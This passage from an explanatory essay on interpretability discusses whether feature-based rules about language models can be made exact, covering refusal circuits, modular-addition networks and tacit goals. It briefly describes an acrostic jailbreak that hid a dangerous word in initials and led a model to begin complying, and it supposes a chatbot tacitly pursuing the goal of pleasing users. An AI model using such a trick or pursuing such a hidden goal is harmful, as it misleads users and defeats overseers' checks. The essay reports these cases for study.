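The rough rule predicts the reverse of what happened in the last two cases, since the model invented a paper for the better-known person. Under a more careful rule, the assistant declines unless the "known" features are strong enough to suppress "can't answer", and it invents an answer when they are strong enough but the model hasn't learned the fact.

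Interventions support this account. When the researchers activated the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Activating them in the Batson prompt made the model invent a paper. Suppressing them in the Karpathy prompt eventually made it decline to answer, and suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

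However, activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline, even though a simple reading of the circuit suggests it would. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues take these results as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. The missing part might consist of more features, in which case the rule could still be homonomic, but these experiments don't establish that.

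The careful rule also covers both whether the model declines to answer and whether an answer it gives is invented. Declining may depend only on features, but whether an answer is invented depends partly on facts outside the network, as does the truth of a statement about France's capital. The circuit therefore makes precise when the model attempts an answer. To predict when the answer will be wrong, researchers would need to check the facts or find a feature that reliably shows whether the model has learned them.

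### Many causes with one effect

Adding features to a rule is less useful if the list never ends. A model might refuse requests about explosives, poisons, hacking and countless other dangers, with a separate feature for each. Using global weights, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular kinds of harm feed into more general "harmful request" features, which lead to refusals. They suggest that the model learns the separate categories during its initial training on ordinary text, and later training as an assistant connects them.

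This partly answers the worry about multiple realisation. A feature rule doesn't have to list every danger if the network itself groups them under a general feature. The rule could be that the model refuses when "harmful request" is active, and a new danger that activated that feature would need no new condition. But the researchers found several dozen influential refusal features, which fall into several loose groups, so no single feature determines whether the model refuses.

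Another case is harder to reconcile with this view. In one experiment, a user hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words, and the model began to comply, then stopped at the start of a new sentence. Features that respond to the start of a sentence seemed to trigger the refusal. When the researchers switched these features off but kept the attention patterns frozen, the model mostly refused anyway, and more directly. When they let the attention patterns change, the model went on complying. Switching off the same features had opposite effects depending on whether attention could change, which the graph doesn't explain.

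Supporters can reply that attention patterns are also computed from activations. A head compares the activation at one token with those at earlier tokens, so supporters might be able to describe it as comparing features. Ameisen and colleagues point to earlier work that analyses attention this way. If that description works, the exception is still homonomic, but if features can't predict where a head attends, the rule will need conditions about weights.

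### How much behaviour a small circuit explains

Attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time. Marks and colleagues had already looked for circuits that apply to many sentences of the same form. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks and the activations between layers. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. The circuits included both features and the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as nodes. These errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

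The task was to choose the right form of a verb. The researchers used pairs of texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the model's preference for "are" over "is":

*m* = log P("are") − log P("is").

They judged a feature's importance by how much *m* would change if the feature took its value from "The teachers" while the model read "The teacher". Running the model separately for each feature would take too long, so they approximated the change from the slope of *m* with respect to each feature's strength. They kept the features and errors with the largest estimated effects.

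They then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with everything averaged) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything averaged).

For instance, if these three values of *m* were 2.0, 0.5 and 3.0, faithfulness would be 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

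Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Switching off a few feature nodes destroyed the performance, while the same effect took hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of circuit sizes isn't quite fair, because a single error node can contain a great deal of information. When they removed the errors in the activations between layers, the circuits did much worse. The advantage over neurons may also be less general than it looked, since the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims that circuits made of neurons can be small too.

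The researchers examined a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…", where the main verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and favour matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause about the managers, and the model carries the information about "athlete" to that point. A rough rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun would fail on these sentences, and the circuit shows which additional features prevent the mistake. The circuit was small enough for people to label by hand, but its faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning it left out most of what the model does on this task.

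The same researchers also used features to remove exceptions from a classifier's behaviour. They trained it to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, it got only 61.9% of professions right overall and 24.4% for the group it handled worst. A person then read the labels of the features in its circuit and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy rose to 88.5% overall and 76.0% for the worst group. After some retraining, the figures were 93.1% and 89.0%, close to those of a classifier trained on balanced data.

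This is good evidence that features caused many of the classifier's errors, and that a person could recognise those features from their labels without seeing any counterexamples. The remaining errors could have other causes.

### Networks trained to have simpler circuits

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoid the need for a dictionary by training the network with most of its weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. Neurons can then serve as the features, with no reconstruction error, and having so few connections may keep a rule about them short.

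The researchers trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it, fixing every other part of the network at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

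One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron is active for either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the point where the text ends.

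A circuit for nested lists is an even better example of a homonomic refinement. In Python, a list inside another list must end with two closing brackets. To detect a nested list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A later attention head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

Suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. One open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so the list is treated as flat. Two in 10 average 0.2, which is enough for nested. But two in 50 average only 0.04, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and found it in the complete model. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake.

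The exception to "the model closes nested lists correctly" can therefore be described simply in terms of a feature's strength. The researchers also predicted where it would occur, which is much stronger evidence than adding a condition to fit failures they had already seen. Their prediction relied on a fact about the weights, that the attention head takes an average, but once they knew this, they could state the rule using the strength of the "nesting depth" feature.

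*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from circuits to single weights. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

It isn't clear how far this applies to the models people use. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are very inefficient to train and are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even in the circuits they studied, some neurons had a clear meaning on the task but not on the rest of the training data. They are trying to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training maps between the two models' activations, but have only preliminary results so far. The bracket circuit shows that some findings about some networks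 are homonomic, but not that training usually produces such networks.

### Whether networks contain explanations in terms of features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a more general, philosophical reason for optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that performs well on new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call the ideal version of this explanation the *ur-explanation*. It describes the network's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of the structures the network has learned.

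On this view, a correct explanation must give the right outputs, and its intermediate steps must match the network's activations layer by layer. For example, two programs could both sort a list correctly, one by swapping neighbouring items and the other by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item. A description of the first program would predict the second's output but be wrong about how the second works.

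Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that philosophers use to support scientific theories. According to that argument, the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true and if things like electrons didn't exist. They argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its internal structure didn't roughly correspond to structure in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of the network. In their view, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions have the expected effects, it is probably close to the ur-explanation. They conclude that we should be realists about features.

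Beckmann and Queloz describe a phenomenon that fits this picture, in which some networks first memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones. After much more training, they can suddenly improve on new examples while becoming simpler by several measures. Training seems to have replaced a long list of memorised cases with a general method, which researchers could hope to describe in a short rule.

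This doesn't imply that the rule will be about features in the sense of directions in activation space. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "feature" for any variable that plays a part in the network's computation. They say they don't assume, as sparse autoencoders do, that features are stored in a particular way. If a feature is whatever the computation uses, an explanation in terms of features is bound to exist, but it might involve curved shapes in activation space, or something else that no list of directions captures well. The argument would support the strong feature hypothesis only with separate evidence that the variables are directions.

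The argument also doesn't imply that the rule will be exact. A network could succeed because its structure roughly matches the world, and an explanation could succeed because it roughly matches the network. A rule that is right in 920 cases out of 1,000 may be far too successful to be a coincidence, but the argument doesn't establish what would account for the other 80.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer a compact explanation in terms of learned features to a complete record of the network's calculations, which is exact but not illuminating. But even if a compact explanation would be better, it may not exist. They accept that some networks may have memorised their answers or rely on a jumble of unreliable shortcuts, and in these cases even the ur-explanation may not be very interesting.

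They also leave open whether people could understand the features. Their *principle of explanatory optimism* is that people can understand everything important about how such a network behaves, or, in a weaker version, most of it. They present this as a conjecture, without arguing for it, and allow that networks might use "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Such a concept could still have its own numbered entry in a dictionary, so a rule about numbered entries could still be exact.

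## The view that precision needs another description of the network's internals

On another view, researchers cannot make a rule about features precise by adding more features to it, because a precise account would have to describe something else inside the network, such as its weights or the shapes that its activations form. Findings about features would then be heteronomic, even though everything needed to make them precise is inside the network.

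*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) set out an early version of this view. It concerns the small neural networks that some psychologists used as models of human thought. In these networks, a concept that people have a word for is a pattern of activity over many units (artificial neurons), and each unit takes part in many patterns. The units affect one another according to simple equations, but researchers can usually work out only approximately how the patterns interact. Smolensky therefore proposed that a complete, formal and precise description would generally be feasible only in terms of units, not concepts.

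One of Smolensky's examples is how children learn the past tense. A child may say "went" at first, then switch to "goed" as her vocabulary grows, as if she had lost the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went". In a network model of this process, the same connections produce the past tense of every verb, so no single connection stores that rule. They produce "went" reliably while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. After the network has learned many verbs that end in "-ed", the old connections are too weak to override the new ones. The rule about "go" therefore has an exception, and explaining it takes facts about the strengths of connections. Smolensky compared rules about concepts to classical mechanics, which is accurate enough for many purposes, and the finer theory to quantum mechanics.

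A "France" feature is a direction spread across many neurons, so in Smolensky's scheme it is a pattern, and rules about it would be approximate. But he offered this as a hypothesis and said he wouldn't argue for its scientific merits. A finer description can also still be in terms of features. The units in the past-tense model responded to small details of sound, such as a rounded sound between a front one and a back one. *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argued that the existence of such fine features doesn't settle whether the mind is a network of this kind or something more like a conventional computer.

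Supporting this view requires finding a step in a network's computation that a list of features describes badly, no matter how fine-grained the features are. The best-understood candidate comes from networks whose only task is addition.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised the training pairs, then became almost perfect on the others after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

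The method it had learned uses circles. For example, consider a hypothetical network that adds modulo 12. The numbers 0 to 11 sit 30° apart around a circle, with 0 at 0° and 1 at 30°. The network replaces each number with the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of its point on the circle. For 2, at 60°, these are (0.50, 0.87). For 3, at 90°, they are (0, 1).

Adding the numbers now means adding the angles, and two identities from school trigonometry do this using only products of the coordinates:

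cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 2 + 3, they give (0.50 × 0 − 0.87 × 1, 0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1), or (−0.87, 0.50). This is the point at 150°, where 5 is.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and the result. The score is 1 for 5, 0.87 for 4 and 6, and −1 for 11. The right answer leads by only 0.13. To widen this gap, the network does the same calculation on more circles with different spacing. On a circle where each step is 150°, 5 scores 1 again, but 4 and 6 score −0.87. If the network adds the scores from both circles, 5 gets 2, and the next-highest total is 1, for 3 and 7.

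Each spacing corresponds to a *frequency*, the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. Each has a cosine and a sine, which makes ten directions in the activity of the MLP, the network's middle layer. The network's error fell by half when the researchers kept only the activity along these directions, and it did worse than guessing when they removed that activity instead. Replacing 433 of the layer's 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency had no effect on accuracy.

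These directions respond to a property of the input and affect the output, so they are features. Few people would have guessed them, since a person might well add by carrying digits. But moving from features such as "the first number is 3" to ones such as "the cosine of the first number's angle" only replaces some features with others. Davidson allowed physicists to introduce new physical concepts, and by the same standard this refinement is homonomic.

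Nanda and colleagues showed what went into the MLP layer and what came out, but not how the layer computed one from the other. An MLP has no operation that multiplies one input by another. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

### How a layer doubles an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the gap for a related network that adds modulo 59. Its attention always gives the two numbers equal weight, so the MLP receives the average of their points. In the example of 2 + 3, the average of the points at 60° and 90° lies at 75°, slightly inside the circle. The answer is at 150°, so the MLP has to double the angle.

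It does this with neurons that each have a preferred angle. A neuron responds most strongly when the average point lies at that angle, and its output favours answers at *twice* that angle. Suppose a layer has eight such neurons, with preferred angles 45° apart, and the average point is at 75°:

| Preferred angle | Response: cos(75° − preferred angle) | Favours answers at |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.26 | 0° |
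| 45° | 0.87 | 90° |
| 90° | 0.97 | 180° |
| 135° | 0.50 | 270° |
| The other four | 0, because the cosine is negative | – |

We can treat each response as an arrow of that length, pointing at the angle in the last column. The arrows add up to (−0.71, 0.37), which points at about 153°. The nearest answer is 5, at 150°, since the neighbouring answers are at 120° and 180°.

With more neurons, the sum approaches an integral, the exact area under a curve. If *s* is the angle of the average point, θ is the angle of a possible answer and φ runs over all preferred angles, then

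∫ max(0, cos(*s* − φ)) cos(θ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − 2*s*).

The right-hand side is greatest at the correct answer, θ = 2*s*. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area, as in a Riemann sum.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the angle for a neuron's output was almost exactly twice the angle for its input. The layer's sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5% on average, depending on the frequency. They also proved a limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of numbers. This limit was much looser, between 48% and 70%, because they couldn't efficiently calculate how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out. They trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and in those 100 the measured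 errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. So the account fits many such networks, but not all equally well.

### Which steps needed new terms

One exception in this network can be repaired in terms of features. To add 1 and 7 modulo 12, the network averages the points at 30° and 210°. These are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double. Circles with other spacings help, and Yip and colleagues found that a second frequency does too. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. On the circle for this second frequency, 1 and 7 are both at 60°, so they don't cancel. The neurons' weights shift this second signal by 180°, to 240°, which is where the correct answer, 8, lies on the original circle. A rule that mentions both frequencies therefore covers the exception.

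By contrast, "the layer doubles the angle" is a rule about features, and it is slightly wrong. In the invented layer, an average point at 90° gives exactly 180°, but one at 75° gives 153° instead of 150°. A researcher could correct the rule in terms of features alone by listing the error for each angle. The list would be exact because the layer's output depends only on its input.

Yip and colleagues would not count such a list as understanding. They judge an explanation by how much work it takes to check what the layer does. If checking requires running the layer on every possible pair, the explanation is no shorter than the behaviour itself. By contrast, the spacing of the neurons' preferred angles, a fact about the weights, accounts for all the errors at once. But the short version of the rule also refers to angles, so it uses the mixed vocabulary that Yalowitz said Davidson had overlooked.

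A defender of features could count each neuron as a feature and treat the weights as constants in the rule, as researchers do when they add up the inputs to a feature in an attribution graph. The rule would then be an exact sum over 512 features. But the integral explains why the answer comes out right, which the sum alone doesn't. The network only approximates the integral, so Yip and colleagues got a short explanation with a small, measurable error by using it. The addition network is therefore better evidence that other terms are needed for a short explanation than that they are needed for an exact one.

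### One algorithm or two

If networks trained on the same data learn different algorithms, a precise rule about one network may not apply to another. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that this happens even with modular addition. Some networks used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong's team called the "clock" because it adds angles. Others used what the team called the "pizza" method, which averages two points. The method a network learned depended on details such as how its attention worked, and some networks contained both.

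Yip and colleagues' results make the distinction between clock and pizza networks less clear. In a pure pizza network, scores should be weaker when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. But in their pizza network the second frequency evened out the scores, so the clock formula fitted them better than the pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention all follow one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, among the numbers below 12, only 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and only 1, 5 and 9 leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so 5 is the only number in both groups.

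A prime such as 59 doesn't divide into equal groups like these, so the networks use approximate ones. On the circle with 30° steps, a neuron whose preferred angle is 0° is active for 10, 11, 0, 1 and 2. On the circle with 150° steps, a similar neuron is active for 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10. If both are active, the answer is probably 0, 2 or 10, and neurons with other preferred angles and frequencies narrow it down. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained followed this pattern. When the modulus was 66, which has exact groups, every kind of network tended to use the frequencies that produce them.

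McCracken and colleagues describe this algorithm as a template. Two programs can search a network of roads in the same order while storing the places still to visit in different ways, and clocks and pizzas could differ like that. Their proposal therefore allows for multiple realisation, in which several lower-level mechanisms implement the same higher-level algorithm.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, argues that even the mechanisms are alike. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped all the neurons with the same frequency, rather than examining neurons one at a time, and plotted the inputs to the whole group for every pair of numbers. Both networks produced the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more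 than 99% of the variance. Averaging two points on a circle produces this shape, so the supposed clock was averaging too. They conclude that the clock as first described doesn't arise naturally.

Not every network formed a disc. When a network without attention received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which took four dimensions. The researchers found a single formula behind both shapes. Each neuron's input is one wave for the first number plus one for the second:

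cos(A + φ₁) + cos(B + φ₂)

If the shifts φ₁ and φ₂ match in every neuron, the group forms a disc. If they vary independently, it forms a torus.

This supports the view better than the doubling step does, because the geometry gives researchers a rule about the disc that carries over from one network to another. The neurons have different numbers and preferred angles in each network, so a rule about neuron 212 in one doesn't help predict what neuron 212 does in another.

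### Circles and curves in language models

Language models also contain circles. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in *Not all language model features are linear* (2024) that the activations for the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the twelve months. They found these circles in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in the more capable Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They asked the two larger models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Moving the activation to another day's place on the circle shifted the model's answer towards the correct answer for that day. This is evidence that the models use the circle, but not that they compute the answer by rotating around it.

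Any two directions define a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for when a two-dimensional pattern is a single feature. They ruled out patterns that split into two independent parts, such as a feature for language and another for politeness. They also ruled out mixtures of features that never occur together. The circular pattern for the days of the week passed the test because a day's position on the circle determines both coordinates.

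Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, October 2025). To predict a line break, the model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, though its input consists of tokens of varying lengths. They found that the activations for different counts lie along a curve that bends through a handful of dimensions, and that only nearby counts have similar activations. A separate direction for every count would take far more dimensions, while on a short straight line neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart.

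The model represents the line width on a similar curve. An attention head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two curves match best when the line is nearly full. The model then compares the space left with the length of the next word, and predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

### What a list of features leaves out

A sparse autoencoder can describe a curve as a series of separate features. Gurnee and colleagues found such a series for the character count, in which each feature was active over a range of counts that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges. Whether this description loses anything depends on how researchers use the features.

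Suppose a dictionary has twelve features spaced 30° apart, like the hours on a clock, and an activation of length 1 points halfway between two neighboring features. If only one feature is active, the reconstruction error has a length of at least 0.26. If the two nearest features are both active, each with a strength of 0.52, there is no error, but the ratio of their strengths now determines the exact position. A rule based only on which features are active can't distinguish this point from one slightly nearer to either feature. Anthropic's line-break circuit needs fairly fine distinctions, since a six-letter word may fit where a seven-letter word doesn't.

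A rule that includes the strengths can be exact, but it may be very long. With one feature for each day and one for each number of days from zero to six, a rule for "two days from Monday" and similar questions has 49 cases. Someone who knows about the circle can replace them with a single instruction to turn by one-seventh of the circle for each day. The list of features also doesn't show that Tuesday is next to Monday. The angles between the features' directions show this, but researchers ignore them if they keep only the strengths. A larger dictionary might cut the same curve into more pieces.

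Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The features were useful for finding the mechanism, and the curve gave a simpler account of how it works. As with the addition network, the main benefit of changing the description is that it becomes shorter. For seven days, a table of 49 cases is only inconvenient. But for a quantity that varies continuously, any list of separate cases leaves gaps that researchers have to account for, and the natural way to do so is to describe the curve.

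### Taking the weights apart

Another way to describe a network's internals is to start from its weights. Sharkey and colleagues explain why the obvious parts of a network are poor units for this. Attention heads, like neurons, often do several unrelated jobs, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Researchers need to find the network's natural divisions, or "joints", which may not match the parts its designers specified.

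*Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to find them. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. A good decomposition uses as few components as possible on any one input, and each component is as simple as possible. For example, a very small network might multiply its input by the first of these grids of weights, which splits into the other two:

| Original weights | Component 1 | Component 2 |
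|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), component 1 produces the network's whole output, (3, 3). Component 2 produces (0, 0), so researchers could delete it without changing the result. For the input (1, −1), component 2 produces the whole output, (1, −1), and component 1 produces (0, 0). If every input is a multiple of one of these two, the network has two separate mechanisms, although both use all four of its weights. Looking at the weights one by one, or one row at a time, wouldn't reveal the mechanisms.

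Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and tested it on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered those mechanisms, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published later that year, introduced a successor that needs less compute and is more stable. It trains a second network to predict which components each input needs, and checks the predictions by randomly weakening the components that should be unnecessary.

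Lee Sharkey, who worked on both methods, has argued that researchers should treat mechanisms as basic and explain features in terms of them. Researchers with a feature dictionary still have to work out separately how the network gets from one pattern to the next, and the dictionary doesn't explain why the patterns have their geometry. If researchers knew the mechanism that shifts a day forward, they could explain why the patterns for the days lie on a circle. Sharkey sees reconstruction errors and curved features as signs that the feature approach started from the wrong units.

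For anyone who wants exact rules, the components have a clear advantage over the features in a dictionary, because together they add up to the network's weights and leave nothing out. But a readable rule mentions only the few components that seem necessary for a given input, and the ones it omits may have small effects, so the rule can still have exceptions. The tests in both papers also used networks far smaller than the models people use, so they show that the method can find mechanisms in simple cases, but not whether large models divide up as neatly.

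### Whether curves count as features

One reply is that circles and curves are features too. Engels and colleagues call the circle of days a multi-dimensional feature, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's broad definition of a feature includes it. On this reading, replacing seven directions with one circle improves the list of features, and the finding stays homonomic. Only the narrower claim that features are always single directions would be false.

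*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives this reply some support. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, and earlier researchers had found that these networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a complicated method with no short description. The paper attributes this apparent complexity to the order in which those researchers had placed the numbers around the circle.

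Multiplication can be turned into addition, as it is with logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, multiplying them means adding the exponents. The result is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If the numbers go around the circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, multiplying them means adding their angles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that with this ordering, the network uses only a few frequencies and its neurons fall into clear groups. The apparent failure of the feature vocabulary was due to a poor choice of features. The same could be true of some cases that now seem to need a different vocabulary.

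But the reply is trivial if any region or shape in activation space can be a feature, because the whole space is then a feature too, and no result could count against the claim that findings about features are homonomic.

Researchers could keep the claim testable by deciding in advance which shapes a feature can have, such as single directions and circles, and then testing rules about those features on new texts. If the rules fail and a rule about the weights succeeds with fewer conditions, the finding needed a different vocabulary. By this standard, the circle of days is a modest extension of the feature vocabulary. The doubling step in the addition network is harder to describe in terms of features, because the short explanation of its errors is the spacing of the neurons' preferred angles. That spacing is the same whatever numbers the network is adding, so it isn't a pattern of activity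 that responds to the input, and allowing features to have more dimensions wouldn't capture it.

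## The view that behaviour needs a theory in psychological or behavioural terms

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since an opponent who knew about the habit could usually chase the queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that the habit emerged from the program's computations, and that nothing inside the program amounted to "I should get my queen out early".

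On this view, many regularities in what networks do are visible only in psychological or behavioural terms, and a rule about features will miss them however many features it mentions. For example, a chatbot could be trying to please its users even if no feature, circuit or group of weights represents pleasing anyone.

### Tacit representation

Dennett used *tacit representation* for cases where something is true of how a system behaves but no single internal state stands for it. An *explicit* representation is an identifiable state with a particular content, such as a cell in a spreadsheet or a feature for France.

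Dennett argued that some tacit representation is unavoidable. Suppose a chess player works out where a knight can go by consulting an inner statement of the rule. She then has to apply the statement. If applying it takes a second statement, applying the second takes a third, and so on. At some point she must be able to apply a statement without consulting another.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked where the queen habit might come from. It might not be tacit, because the program could contain a rule to adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece, which early in the game is the queen. The program would then create a goal about the queen whenever it played, though nobody who read the program would find that goal in it.

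Cummins set that case aside and described others in which the goal never appears. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, ordinary opening moves will score badly, so the program will reach the queen too soon. Or the program might use poor tactics to control the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compared this case to directions to his house that say only when to turn and how many houses to count. Someone could follow them to the house, but nobody could work out where it is from the directions alone.

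How to make the rule "the program brings its queen out early" precise depends on why the program does it. If the cause is the scoring, a precise rule can be written in terms of the scores and the order of the search, which are internal to the program. If the cause is the tactics, the rule may fail against weak opponents, and a precise version has to include how the opponent plays.

A chatbot's users are like the opponents. A rule about how whole conversations go depends partly on what the users will write next, and no description of the network's internals includes that.

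Cummins also imagined a program with an explicit instruction to bring out the queen early. The program carries out the instruction without representing it as a fact or a goal. Cummins denied that this program believes it should bring out its queen, because a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence, and the instruction is neither. Following a rule is not enough for belief, since even a rubber band follows a rule when it stretches under a pull. Cummins accepted that psychological descriptions of such systems are common and useful, but he thought Dennett was too relaxed about what makes them true.

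### Goals without goal features

In 2024 the critic who named the strong feature hypothesis used Dennett's idea to argue against that hypothesis. One example was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. AlphaZero uses a neural network to evaluate positions, but much of its strength comes from searching through possible continuations. If it selects a move because of a very long search, some variable will record the choice, but there may be no place in the system that records the reasons. Many animals likewise behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they do so through many separate behaviours, and nothing in them needs to represent that goal.

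If a network's goals can be tacit in this way, researchers can't show that the network is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. A rule about a tacit goal would also be hard to restate in terms of features, because no feature would represent the goal.

These examples show that tacit goals are possible, but not that language models have them. AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that runs outside its neural network, and the critic would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. AlphaZero is a better analogy for an AI agent, which may call a language model hundreds of times and store notes in files between calls. A plan that emerges over those calls could be tacit even if researchers knew every feature in the model.

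The critic also questioned what a concept feature explains. Suppose someone explains how a network recognises Arabic by saying that it has an Arabic feature. This only postpones the explanation, because the feature might respond only to the letters of the alphabet, or it might also respond to grammar, which would be much harder to explain. In a later review of the essay, the critic asked how a feature understands a concept, if a model understands the concept by activating that feature. The critic now thought this objection had probably always been enough to refute the claim that every feature has a meaning people can grasp, and that the essay's title should have said outright that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. A weaker hypothesis, that directions are a network's main internal format whether or not people can interpret them, seemed more defensible to the critic, though still doubtful.

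This is a good objection to the view that a list of labelled features explains understanding, but it is less damaging to the claim that findings about features are homonomic. An attribution graph explains the activity of the "Texas" features by tracing it to the "Dallas" features, and traces their activity to the words of the prompt. The explanation ends there and doesn't require any feature to understand anything. A rule built from such links could be exact without explaining meaning to a philosopher's satisfaction.

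### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. By this test, the chess program's goal could be real, and not just an observer's interpretation, even if no internal state stands for it.

His example is a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If every row consists of ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, one short sentence can replace the whole list. If random noise has changed some dots, the sender also has to list the exceptions, but the total may still be well below 900 bits.

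How much the sender saves depends on the noise. If noise has flipped a fraction *p* of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

| Dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

The pattern is still worth mentioning when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but when half are wrong, listing the exceptions takes as much space as the picture itself, so there is no pattern left.

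The test also rules out making a description look shorter by hiding information in a definition. A sender could name one particular picture "F" and transmit a single letter, but a code with a name for every possible picture would need names up to 900 bits long. Inventing a feature that is active on exactly the texts where a rule fails hides information in the same way, because its definition contains the whole list of exceptions.

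We can apply Dennett's test to the invented rule about Paris, which failed in 80 of 1,000 texts. Listing those 80 exceptions takes about 400 bits. Suppose the condition "unless the user wants a wrong answer" picks out 70 of them and no other texts. Listing the other ten takes about 80 bits, so the condition saves about 320 bits.

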